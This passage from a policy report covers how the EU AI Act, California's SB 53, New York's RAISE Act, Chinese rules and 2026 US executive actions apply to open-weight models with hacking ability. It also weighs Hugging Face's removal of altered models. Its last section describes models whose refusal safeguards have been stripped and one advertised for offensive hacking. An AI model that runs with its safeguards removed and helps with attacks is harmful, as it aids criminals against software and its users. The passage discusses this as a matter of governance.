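GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its parameters at a time. By this estimate, it would cross the EU threshold after training on about 42 trillion tokens and California's after about 417 trillion. Large models usually train on tens of trillions, so GLM-5.3 could be above or below the EU threshold but is probably well below California's. Its later training would add to the total, but probably not enough to reach California's threshold.

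China's 2023 rules apply to AI services offered to the public in China and mainly concern content and users' rights. They barely address publishing a model that can hack. The export restrictions China proposed in October could matter more to people outside China, if officials apply them to published weights.

| Rule | Main requirement | Whom it can reach | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing and risk reduction for models with systemic risk | Developers that offer models in the EU, including foreign ones | Hard to enforce against a company with no European business |
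| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Large developers that do business in California | Models trained with less computing power |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar duties, with faster reports | Large developers that do business in New York | Smaller companies |
| China's 2023 rules | Control of content and protection of users | Services for the public in China | Use of published weights abroad |

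These rules apply to companies that develop models or offer them as a service. Someone who alters a downloaded copy and uses it to attack a software library breaks ordinary computer crime laws, but police have to identify that person before they can enforce those laws.

### The US government's position since 2024

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open weights, because it found too little evidence to justify doing so. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. The best open models of the time were far worse at hacking than today's, so this advice is mostly of historical interest.

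President Trump signed an executive order in early June 2026 that set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing of model releases, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Officials were to develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, which was compulsory, came less than two weeks later.

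In July, a senior official did not rule out further action on open-source models because of concerns about China, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). In August, the government reportedly exempted American open-weight models from its review of frontier models (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, 2026). But officials told AI companies the same week that they were considering extending the review to them, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

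The government has promoted American open models abroad. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wants them to become a leading choice around the world, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exemption helps American developers compete with Chinese ones, but it exempts from review the open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

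By mid-October the government had still not published its review framework, so outsiders couldn't be sure which models it covered. In a Lawfare article, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice.

### Hosting platforms as a point of control

A platform such as Hugging Face can remove a model no matter which country its developer is in, so it is one of the few places where an American company or the US government could limit the distribution of Chinese weights.

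Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Enforcement has been uneven, according to the Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Other models with similar advertising stayed up, and Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it treated them differently.

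In July the site had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. That number doesn't measure the danger, because the models vary widely in ability and people may want an unrestricted model for many reasons. One developer of software that removes refusals told Stokel-Walker that the process only makes a model answer questions. By this argument, the policy should cover an altered model only if it was designed for attacks.

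Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, considers easy access a risk in itself. He accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering altered models to everyone. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called such models "certainly problematic". Andrew Arditi, who has researched how models refuse requests, felt "a bit torn".

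A rule based on how a model is advertised is easy to avoid, since an uploader can describe the same model differently. A stricter policy could cover every capable model with its safeguards removed, however it is described. This would catch more of the dangerous copies, but also some that defenders use to study attacks without the model refusing. The platform could vet those defenders and give them access.

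Removing a model from Hugging Face doesn't delete existing copies, and people can share them elsewhere. But weights as large as GLM-5.2's are expensive to store and slow to transfer, so losing the main distribution site would probably stop some casual users, though a well-funded criminal group would need only one copy from another source.
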